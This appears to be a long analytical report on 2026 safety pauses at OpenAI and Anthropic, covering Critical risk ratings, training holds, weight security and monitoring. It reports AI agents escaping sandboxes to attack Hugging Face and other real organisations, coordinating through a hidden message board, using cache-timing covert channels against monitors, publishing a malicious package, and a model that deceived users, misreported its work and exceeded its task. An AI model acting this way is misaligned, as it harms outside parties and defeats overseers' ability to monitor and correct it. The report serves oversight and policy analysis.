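OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to misuse with jailbreaks meant to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added classifiers outside the model and monitored risky accounts more closely.

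To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model to date.

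The difference is large, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and a model that recognised the trap would also have left the bait alone. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios took another of his remarks as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned. The 1 September results suggest otherwise, at least compared with the previous model.

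OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and planned to let in more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Hugging Face had already run into this problem when Anthropic's models refused to help it fight off the July attack, and it turned to an open Chinese model instead.

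OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the release had slipped "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. By this account, the delay began in July, before the first warning and before anyone at OpenAI had reached a conclusion about Astra. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how many weeks the release slipped.

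### What the framework required

Under the April 2025 framework, which was then in force, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Forlini described this as a commitment to pause, and Axios wrote in its first report that the framework required OpenAI to slow down. The text is stricter than either description, since "halt further development" has no obvious exception for the parts of development that are well protected.

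On 7 August, however, the halt rule did not clearly apply. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule, which requires the company to treat a model as dangerous when it cannot show otherwise. OpenAI's policy commits it to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and requires extra protection during development for a model it forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI went beyond the halt rule when it stopped some of the work on Astra on the basis of a possibility.

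After gathering more evidence, OpenAI later concluded that Astra was Critical, and the model had quite likely been Critical all along. If so, the framework called for a complete halt from early August until a Critical standard existed, but OpenAI let some training and evaluation continue.

OpenAI could reply that its new security requirements were the Critical standard, and that it let work continue only where it met them. This seems a fair reading, and on 1 September the company said that Astra's safeguards satisfied the framework. But OpenAI has not published anything it calls a Critical standard. Its posts list kinds of control but not how strong each must be, so outsiders cannot check whether the security for the work that continued was adequate or just what was already in place.

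The same problem affects the largest run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August, four days before telling the public that Astra was Critical. The run was for future versions of Astra, which would presumably be at least as good at hacking. OpenAI says it restarted the run once the new requirements were in place, which is the order set out in the framework.

The run's restart is also the best evidence that any of the five holds was a security delay. OpenAI named the step, gave a reason and tied the end of the hold to a condition. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, not waiting for a fixed period. OpenAI's reasons for holding the run were mixed, however. In August it said it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned, and it emphasized the training environment only in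 September. The two-week pause is less clearly a security delay, because OpenAI never said what had to be finished before training could resume, and the round length could mean it was set in advance.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed any of the dates or conditions. The holds almost certainly happened, since OpenAI had little to gain from inventing delays that it said had come at "great cost". It is less clear how much they slowed the company down.

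OpenAI also did not use its escape clause about less careful rivals, which would have required it to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. It made no such announcement, although Anthropic had said a few days before OpenAI's 18 August post that it did not need to pause work on its own most capable models.

In one respect, events moved much faster than OpenAI had planned for. In the example it published in 2023, staff forecast a Critical rating six months before the model is finished. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of tests, and the model was on sale four weeks later.

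### Whether OpenAI acted too late

The main objection to the halt is that it came weeks after it was obviously needed. Constantin (2026) made this point in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* on the day of the announcement, writing that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards for those tests, but the repeated failures were in containment, which matters more when a model is near the Critical threshold.

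John Strand, who owns a security company, was harsher, according to Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. He said the same companies had been warning everyone else about safeguards for more than a year. "And they didn't do it themselves," he said. Strand wanted outside oversight. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, focused on OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI staff had said at Black Hat that the agents spent months before the attack leaving each other notes on a message board that nobody at the company knew about. Delangue told Fortune that watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

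OpenAI has given several answers, of uneven quality.

One defense of OpenAI is that it acted sooner than its critics knew. On 7 August the public had not heard of any earlier hold, because OpenAI did not reveal the July stop until eleven days later. If that stop did begin around 20 July, the company acted within days of discovering the attack. This is a good answer to the complaint about August, but it does not address the weeks and months before the attack, when the agents were already cooperating unnoticed.

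OpenAI also concluded, from tests after the attack, that its product safeguards would have prevented it. Axios noted that these safeguards were switched off during the evaluation, as part of the testing procedure. This is reassuring for customers, but Constantin's complaint was about research systems, where developers switch safeguards off on purpose and need another way to contain the model.

According to Constantin, Pachocki said that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so underestimating a model also meant weaker protection. The August rule still depends partly on OpenAI's estimate of a model's abilities, because it applies to models "of Sol capability or higher". By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, which leaves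 less room for the same mistake.

OpenAI has also tested the new monitoring on the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff who had an hour to respond would have had plenty of time. OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it ran the replay, and a different attack might be harder to spot. The result still strengthens the objection, since it shows that better monitoring would probably have caught the agents before they harmed an outside company.

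OpenAI was less convincing about its motives. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported its claim that they were part of a wider tightening of standards. But at the same briefing OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything the company was doing was meant to stop something like Hugging Face from happening again, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, which cited CNN. Her account is consistent with the spokesperson's later remark about everything being paused after Hugging Face, and with the dates of at least the first two holds.

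The charge that OpenAI acted late is weaker for Astra itself. OpenAI announced its concern the morning after forming it, and Astra took no part in the July attack. But OpenAI has not said when Astra first became this capable. Some of Astra's RL training was under way before the two-week pause, and full monitoring of its tool use began only on 7 August. If Astra could already build such attacks in June, OpenAI unknowingly trained a Critical model under its old rules for weeks.

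A few people thought the halt went too far. Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine that freely available models had similar abilities and that criminals were already using versions with the refusals removed. In his view, limiting legitimate customers only makes defence harder. His argument applies to restricting Astra's release, but it has little bearing on the training holds, which were meant to stop OpenAI's own models from attacking people.

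### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. It told reporters that it was already rewriting the document. It said most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it designated Astra Critical without doing so. This broke no promise, but the update would have been the natural place to set the Critical standard on which the halt rule depends.

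It is not yet clear whether the new version will bind OpenAI more tightly. The company described an approach that goes beyond the current framework, and it now requires safeguards at stages of training that the old text barely covered. But OpenAI started rewriting its halt rule within weeks of first having to apply it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead.

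There is also some doubt about who will apply the new rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause.

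OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. By then the company had paused training a second time, after another containment failure. Its post of 18 November describes safety reviews between stages of a model's development, which would be an important change if they became binding.

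In May OpenAI (2026) published a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The published rule for a Critical model is therefore still the one from April 2025.

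## Autumn 2026: OpenAI's second pause and what the other developers did

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its test records for anything similar. It found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, and stopped its hacking tests and some of its training. In September another OpenAI model reached the internet from a training run that should have been offline, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra, for a different reason.

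| What the company held | Main concern | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new product features at Anthropic | Weight security and containment | April 2026 | For most teams, by early summer |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Containment | 23 July | Running again by 31 August |
| Higher-risk RL training tasks at Anthropic | Containment and alignment | **No date given** | Most back by 31 August, some still stopped |
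| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Containment | 20 September | 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment | Reported 28 September | Cancelled, with no new date |

### Anthropic stops its hacking tests

On 23 July, Anthropic first saw signs that Claude had got online during test runs. It stopped all its hacking tests and began its search the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. Six of those runs had ended in break-ins.

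The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, provided the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The worst damage came in an exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

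The failure was in containment. It did not put model weights at risk, because the tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. Stopping the tests did not slow training. It could have delayed a release, since Anthropic relies on these tests before launching a model, but the company did not say that it had.

Tests on Anthropic's own systems resumed first, with a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers could resume once they adopted new practices. Before the real test, they must let the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They must also check that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other ways to complete it. Prompts must give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts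 about the environment, since the facts may be wrong.

### The training tasks Anthropic held back

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models "for several weeks". Anthropic used the time to build a second classifier for training, which needed a different design because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

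By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed "the majority of RL". Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better version of the classifier. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether it had stopped most of its RL training or only a few risky tasks, most of which it then restarted. It did not name the models or say whether any of them finished training later because of the pause.

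Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented this as Anthropic doing what OpenAI had done. The two cases are similar in that both companies interrupted RL training to improve containment. But in mid-August Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models, and a stop of several weeks from late July would still have been under way then. Anthropic may not have regarded a partial stop as a pause, or the stop may not have affected its most capable models. The public heard about it only afterwards.

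Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had a reasonable case, since Claude had been misinformed and had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw. The newest of the three models had also stopped when it realised that its target was real. On 31 August Anthropic added two alignment problems to its explanation. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

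The later view fits the evidence better. In all four of its runs against the real company, Opus 4.7 worked out that the system was real and carried on. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so no sandbox had failed. Better containment was a good reason to restart the tests, but it did not fix the behaviour, which could reappear wherever a model has legitimate internet access.

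### Two earlier stops, disclosed in August

Anthropic's August post also described a stop in April that was more closely related to weight security than anything else it had disclosed by then. Its security team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic was running large numbers of autonomous agents on systems designed for people.

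Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic's changes included cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights and blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The default block was considerably stricter than the limits on outgoing data that Anthropic had called preliminary in May 2025.

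Anthropic did pause product work, and progress on security determined when the pause ended. The company did not say that it had postponed a model, and the departure of some researchers from pretraining may or may not have slowed a training run. The security effort strengthened Anthropic's own systems but overlooked the weakness that mattered in July, which was that outside firms ran some of the riskiest tests on their own systems.

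The other April stop, at Anthropic, was over training problems rather than theft or sandboxing. Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its reasoning. For about a month, it froze all changes to its production environments while it rebuilt the system, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. It did not say that it had stopped training.

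The freeze is an alignment measure, but an Anthropic experiment suggests it may also help with containment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and did so more than the company's released models. If flawed training tasks produce models that try to escape, fixing the tasks means the sandbox has fewer escape attempts to stop.

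### OpenAI stops training again

On 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

The new monitoring raised the alert in half the time allowed by the targets OpenAI had set in August. Staff then took more than four times the target time to stop the run, assuming that an unauthorised route to the internet counts as a critical breach, which it surely does.

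OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Pretraining may have continued, because a model has no tools to misuse at that stage. When OpenAI later announced the restart, it mentioned only RL training and internal use.

Press accounts give several triggers for this pause:

- Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* tied it to the chatbot incident.
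- NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentioned the pause just after describing cases in which OpenAI's agents had got into government websites.
- NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dated the incident to 2 September.

OpenAI said in a post on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it paused frontier training on 20 September after a model exploited a DNS misconfiguration. NDTV's date is probably a typo that dropped the zero from 20. The government websites contributed to concern about OpenAI that week, but OpenAI did not give them as the cause of the pause.

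### How the pause ended

The pause began on 20 September, and news of it came out on 25 September. It ended on 1 October, but the public did not learn this until 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI did not publish a test that its systems had to pass before it restarted. It said it used the 11 days to strengthen containment and then attacked its own defences with teams of agents running on its best hacking models. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate them from the real one) and reached the live internet. They also found a way to message each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security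 overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained the fix since February, but no new version had been released.

OpenAI's offline environments still had a few connections for services such as logging and authentication. Its agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses they found in almost every one of these services. A thief inside the network might have used the same routes to send weights out. Closing them therefore probably helped weight security too, though OpenAI presented the work as containment.

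OpenAI's summary of the results is more cautious than it first sounds. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This implies that there were routes, and that OpenAI is relying on the monitors to catch an agent that finds another. The monitors are a reasonable second line of defence if staff act on the alerts, but staff were slow to do so on 20 September.

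OpenAI resumed training, but its frontier models now train without live internet access and practise on an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI will keep this rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI's safety cases, the documented arguments it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead, now cover large-scale attacks by its own agents. Anthropic had also recently begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

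By the four tests, this was the clearest security pause OpenAI had made. The company named a containment failure, stopped specific activities and resumed after repairs. It also stopped more than its framework clearly required, because the halt rule applies only to models rated Critical, and nobody has said this one was. The pause fits better with a September post in which OpenAI said it would respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it could not safeguard. That promise is broader than the halt rule, but OpenAI alone decides when it applies.

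No outside organisation has yet confirmed OpenAI's case for restarting, which depended on its monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system that they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review did not cover the October restart, but it shows that the monitors can have gaps.

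### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of hold

On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better at long tasks and gave up less easily, but it was also more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

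Some coverage still described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a security matter. The web address of *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) contains the words "security concerns", although the article itself describes safety problems and deception. The cancellation also came while OpenAI's training was paused, which added to the confusion, but OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the 20 September incident.

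Perfect containment would have kept the model from reaching the chatbot, so OpenAI would have had no reason to stop training on 20 September. It would still have had to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers would have connected the model to their own files, accounts and software, and no sandbox at OpenAI can stop a model from misusing access that a customer has given it. To make the model ready for release, OpenAI had to find out why the model's behaviour had got worse and train it differently.

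That may be hard, because the improvement and the fault seem to be connected. Training a model not to give up also teaches it to work around obstacles, some of which are deliberate limits. OpenAI's long-running model had shown the same pattern when it spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox. Jain described this as a trade-off.

"Delay" is also an imprecise word for what happened. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model and might use the work in later versions of GPT-6, so customers may eventually get most of these abilities under another name.

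The decision is weaker evidence of costly restraint than the training pause. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, about a week before the cancellation, so its customers already had new products. It also had a commercial reason not to release a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had problems too. Mint reported that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. But in OpenAI's own test, published on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra ignored bait that an older model went after. Without the scores behind Jain's "bar", outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it or how comfortably GPT-6 Astra passed.

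### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other large developers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new top model, on 30 September and limited who could use it at first, according to Business Today. As with Mythos, the developer may have been worried about misuse, been short of computing power, or wanted a few customers to find the faults first. The restriction alone does not show that Google was waiting for any kind of security or that the launch was late.

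Meta did claim a delay, with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying in mid-September that the company had held back a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was specific that the launch was delayed, but "safety and security" could mean weight theft, misuse, misbehaviour by the model or all of them, much like the vague excuse in the Larkfield example. Zuckerberg was also suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and an example of a company restraining itself helped him make that point. The delay may well have been real, but it is unclear from his remark what Meta had to fix.

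The closest xAI has come to taking a position is Elon Musk's public agreement with Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. That agreement is not evidence that xAI held back a training run or launch.

Any of these companies may have delayed a model for security without announcing it. Anthropic's pause in product work in April stayed private for more than four months, and OpenAI resumed training its models three weeks before saying so.

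## October and November 2026: Anthropic postpones pretraining to protect its weights

In the risk section of the prospectus for its stock market listing, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. (A base model is what pretraining produces, and a developer can make several products from one.) Amodei described the delay on 30 November in his second essay on slowing down AI development.

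Anthropic's postponement is the publicly known delay that comes closest to its 2023 promise to have defences against theft ready before training a more dangerous model. OpenAI's holds in August and September interrupted work on models whose weights already existed, and were mostly about containment. Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, so it had no new weights to guard while it improved its security.

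### What Anthropic told investors

The disclosure was already in the version filed on Monday 26 October, according to a news-agency report carried by NDTV. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carried the usual warning that the text was "not complete and may be changed", but the company seems to have kept the disclosure. It was still in the prospectus on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

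Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic as writing that it had "recently" chosen to delay the pretraining "for more than a month". NDTV reported this as a pause in training that had lasted more than a month, as if Anthropic had stopped a run and perhaps already restarted it. But Amodei later said that the run had been due to start in November, so on 26 October it was not yet late, and the "more than a month" Anthropic gave investors was a forecast.

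This assumes that the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, which they almost certainly do. Both concern pretraining of the next frontier model, both cite the risk of weight theft as a main reason, and the lengths they give are consistent. If Anthropic had also postponed an earlier run, Amodei would have had good reason to mention it in the essay, which lists the company's costly choices.

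Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches, which thinks Anthropic uses talk of danger as marketing, believes the company did reschedule something. The disclosure was also slightly against Anthropic's interest, because it meant telling prospective shareholders that the next model would come later than it might have.

Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and hurt revenue. Prospectuses routinely include such warnings, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of them in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. The warning about competitors is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expected to fall behind, whereas the company's statement that it had already delayed a run is a factual claim.

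Anthropic also warned of the opposite danger, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The delay involved both risks, because Anthropic's security was not good enough for the next model and improving it meant accepting some risk of losing ground to rivals.

The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that the company would not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to build better AI. The delay is a modest exception to his reading because Anthropic chose it without waiting for anyone else.

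### What Amodei added

In a paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduced on LessWrong, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment.

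Anthropic admitted that its security fell short of what it wanted for a particular model and said which step it would postpone.

The essay gives two reasons for the delay, alignment and weight security, while reports of the prospectus give only weight security. Alignment may have become a reason only after October. More likely, it was one from the start and Anthropic left it out of the prospectus because investors readily understand why a company would protect its most valuable asset from thieves. That omission would fit thezvi's view that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible in the filing. Weight security is in both versions, so the delay was at least partly for security, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have delayed the run for that reason alone.

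Amodei also writes in the essay that the delay was not a response to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. His claim is plausible because the company's security team had concluded by April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, which gave Anthropic a reason to delay even without an incident.

### Two other holds in the same essay

Amodei described two more holds in the essay, and some reporters ran them together with the pretraining delay.

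| What Anthropic held back | What it was waiting for | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | Better weight security and alignment | Planned for November, moved to January or later |
| General release of some new frontier models | Better classifiers against misuse | **No dates given**; apparently still in force on 30 November |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | **No dates given**; apparently over |

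*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the three holds as one. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, which gave researchers six more weeks to strengthen the safeguards. He also quoted the sentences in which Amodei distinguished the holds. Readers of the article would expect customers to get the model after six weeks, although Amodei tied the release to the classifiers and gave no date. They would also not learn that Anthropic was worried about theft, since the article does not mention model weights. Scripps News, using a CNN report, separated the release hold from the pretraining delay.

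Anthropic is holding back models until its classifiers are ready, and it has postponed a pretraining run until January to secure its weights. Finishing either the classifiers or the security work would not end the other delay.

The hold on general release resembles the one on Mythos earlier in the year, but Amodei did not name the models being held. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, so the hold either began after that or applies only to models more capable than those two. The second possibility fits Amodei's statement that the classifiers fell short of the standard that "more capable models require".

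He said even less about the model whose internal use Anthropic limited. He explained the limit by saying that the company was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls, which suggests the concern was containment and alignment. OpenAI had withdrawn its long-running model from staff for much the same reason, whereas Anthropic seems only to have restricted access.

### The security work

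Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights and the technology behind them. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, the methods a rival could use to train a comparable model without the weights.

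A separate cluster allows much tighter limits on outgoing data. In 2025 Anthropic had to leave enough bandwidth for answers to customers, but a training run needs to send out very little. At 1 million bits a second, a tenth of the lowest limit in the earlier illustration, copying the same two-terabyte model would take 185 days, which may well be longer than the training run.

The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. That is probably true, since companies that searched their software with Mythos also reported thousands of flaws.

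The number of issues fixed is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Many may have been old software versions or careless settings that a thief could not have used, and a few may have opened a route to the weights. The number also doesn't indicate how many issues remained. Still, Anthropic's earlier work had missed a great many weaknesses in its systems, and an attacker with a comparable model could have searched for the same ones.

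Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, using Claude to write it faster. It was already scanning outside packages in 2025. Later, Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test and 15 real systems installed it, which showed Anthropic how easily such packages can spread.

Replacing outside packages with code written by Claude has its own risks. Thousands of programmers may have examined a widely used package over many years, while the new code has had far fewer readers and will contain new mistakes. Replacement also gives Claude a larger part in protecting the weights of its successors. Anthropic has said that it worries about sabotage by its own models, so it will need to review this code for sabotage. Anthropic is unlikely to finish replacing so much software by January, so some of this work will probably continue after the training run starts.

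The remaining changes concern alignment. Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pretraining data. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it now assesses how the algorithm would affect safety and how easily people could monitor the resulting model.

The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mostly from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Mathur reported that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that they came from the same three areas. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so 100 people is about 2% of the company.

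The effect on research is larger than two percent, because the people moved would otherwise help build the next model. The roughly 150 engineers Anthropic moved in April came from product teams, so the autumn move probably reduces future capability more per person. The group is divided among alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Anthropic has not said how many of them will work on protecting the weights.

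### The thieves Anthropic is planning for

Anthropic's own policy requires it to protect its current models only to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover states that target the company specifically. The new measures look like preparation for stronger attackers than the standard covers. RAND recommends isolated networks mainly as a defense against the most capable states. Few criminals have the patience and money to plant code in a supplier's software, and algorithmic secrets are most useful to another AI developer or a government that supports one.

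RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested a reason to expect more of these attackers. He thought American companies had made it much harder for Chinese developers to distil their models, which would make stealing the weights more attractive. He gave no evidence that this had happened. But distillation and theft are two ways of getting the same abilities, so blocking one does increase the incentive to try the other.

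Reports of the prospectus and the essay mention no Security Level, and Anthropic's descriptions of its security measures are too general to place the company on RAND's scale. For example, a restricted cluster could stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence service, depending on how many people can enter it and what else it connects to.

The length of the delay suggests an upper limit on the level of security Anthropic is aiming for. RAND thought the critical measures against the most capable states might take about five years. Karnofsky had written in February that protecting Anthropic's most dangerous future models from state-backed thieves could mean pausing "potentially for years". A company that expects to be ready in six weeks, or even three months, must be aiming for a lower level of protection or finishing work it began long before. Some of the work does go back to April, when Anthropic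 started its security push.

The delay also protects only the next model. The weights of Mythos 5.2 and the other Anthropic models that staff and customers now use already exist, so postponing a training run does not protect them. Those weights will be safer only if Anthropic also moves them to the restricted clusters or repairs its other systems well enough.

### A standard that Anthropic's policy did not set

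Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the delay. Since February it has promised a delay only for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and only if Anthropic has a significant lead or its competitors are already well protected. Amodei described a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with a significant lead, and he did not claim that his rivals were well protected.

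Anthropic did roughly what its original pledge would have required, eight months after dropping the pledge. In February it had turned security requirements that it expected to miss into recommendations for the whole industry, but in the autumn it set itself a higher standard and postponed the training run to meet it.

The postponement counts against the suspicion that developers only choose standards they already meet. But the 2023 promise included a published test of which thieves the security had to stop, and Anthropic has published no such test for its autumn standard. It may have worked out what security the next model needed and found that the work would take about six weeks, or it may have based the standard on what it could do in about six weeks. Outsiders would not be able to tell which in January.

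### What six weeks costs

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He said leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and Chinese models rarely more than six to 12 months behind.

The delay may be longer than six weeks. Moving a start from 20 November to 1 January is a delay of exactly six weeks, but moving it from 1 November to 31 January is a delay of 13. Amodei said "at least," which is consistent with any length in between. The table compares both lengths with different leads.

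| Size of the lead | Share lost to a six-week delay | Share lost to a 13-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% | All of it, and a month more |
| 3 months | 46% | All of it |
| 4 months | 34% | 75% |
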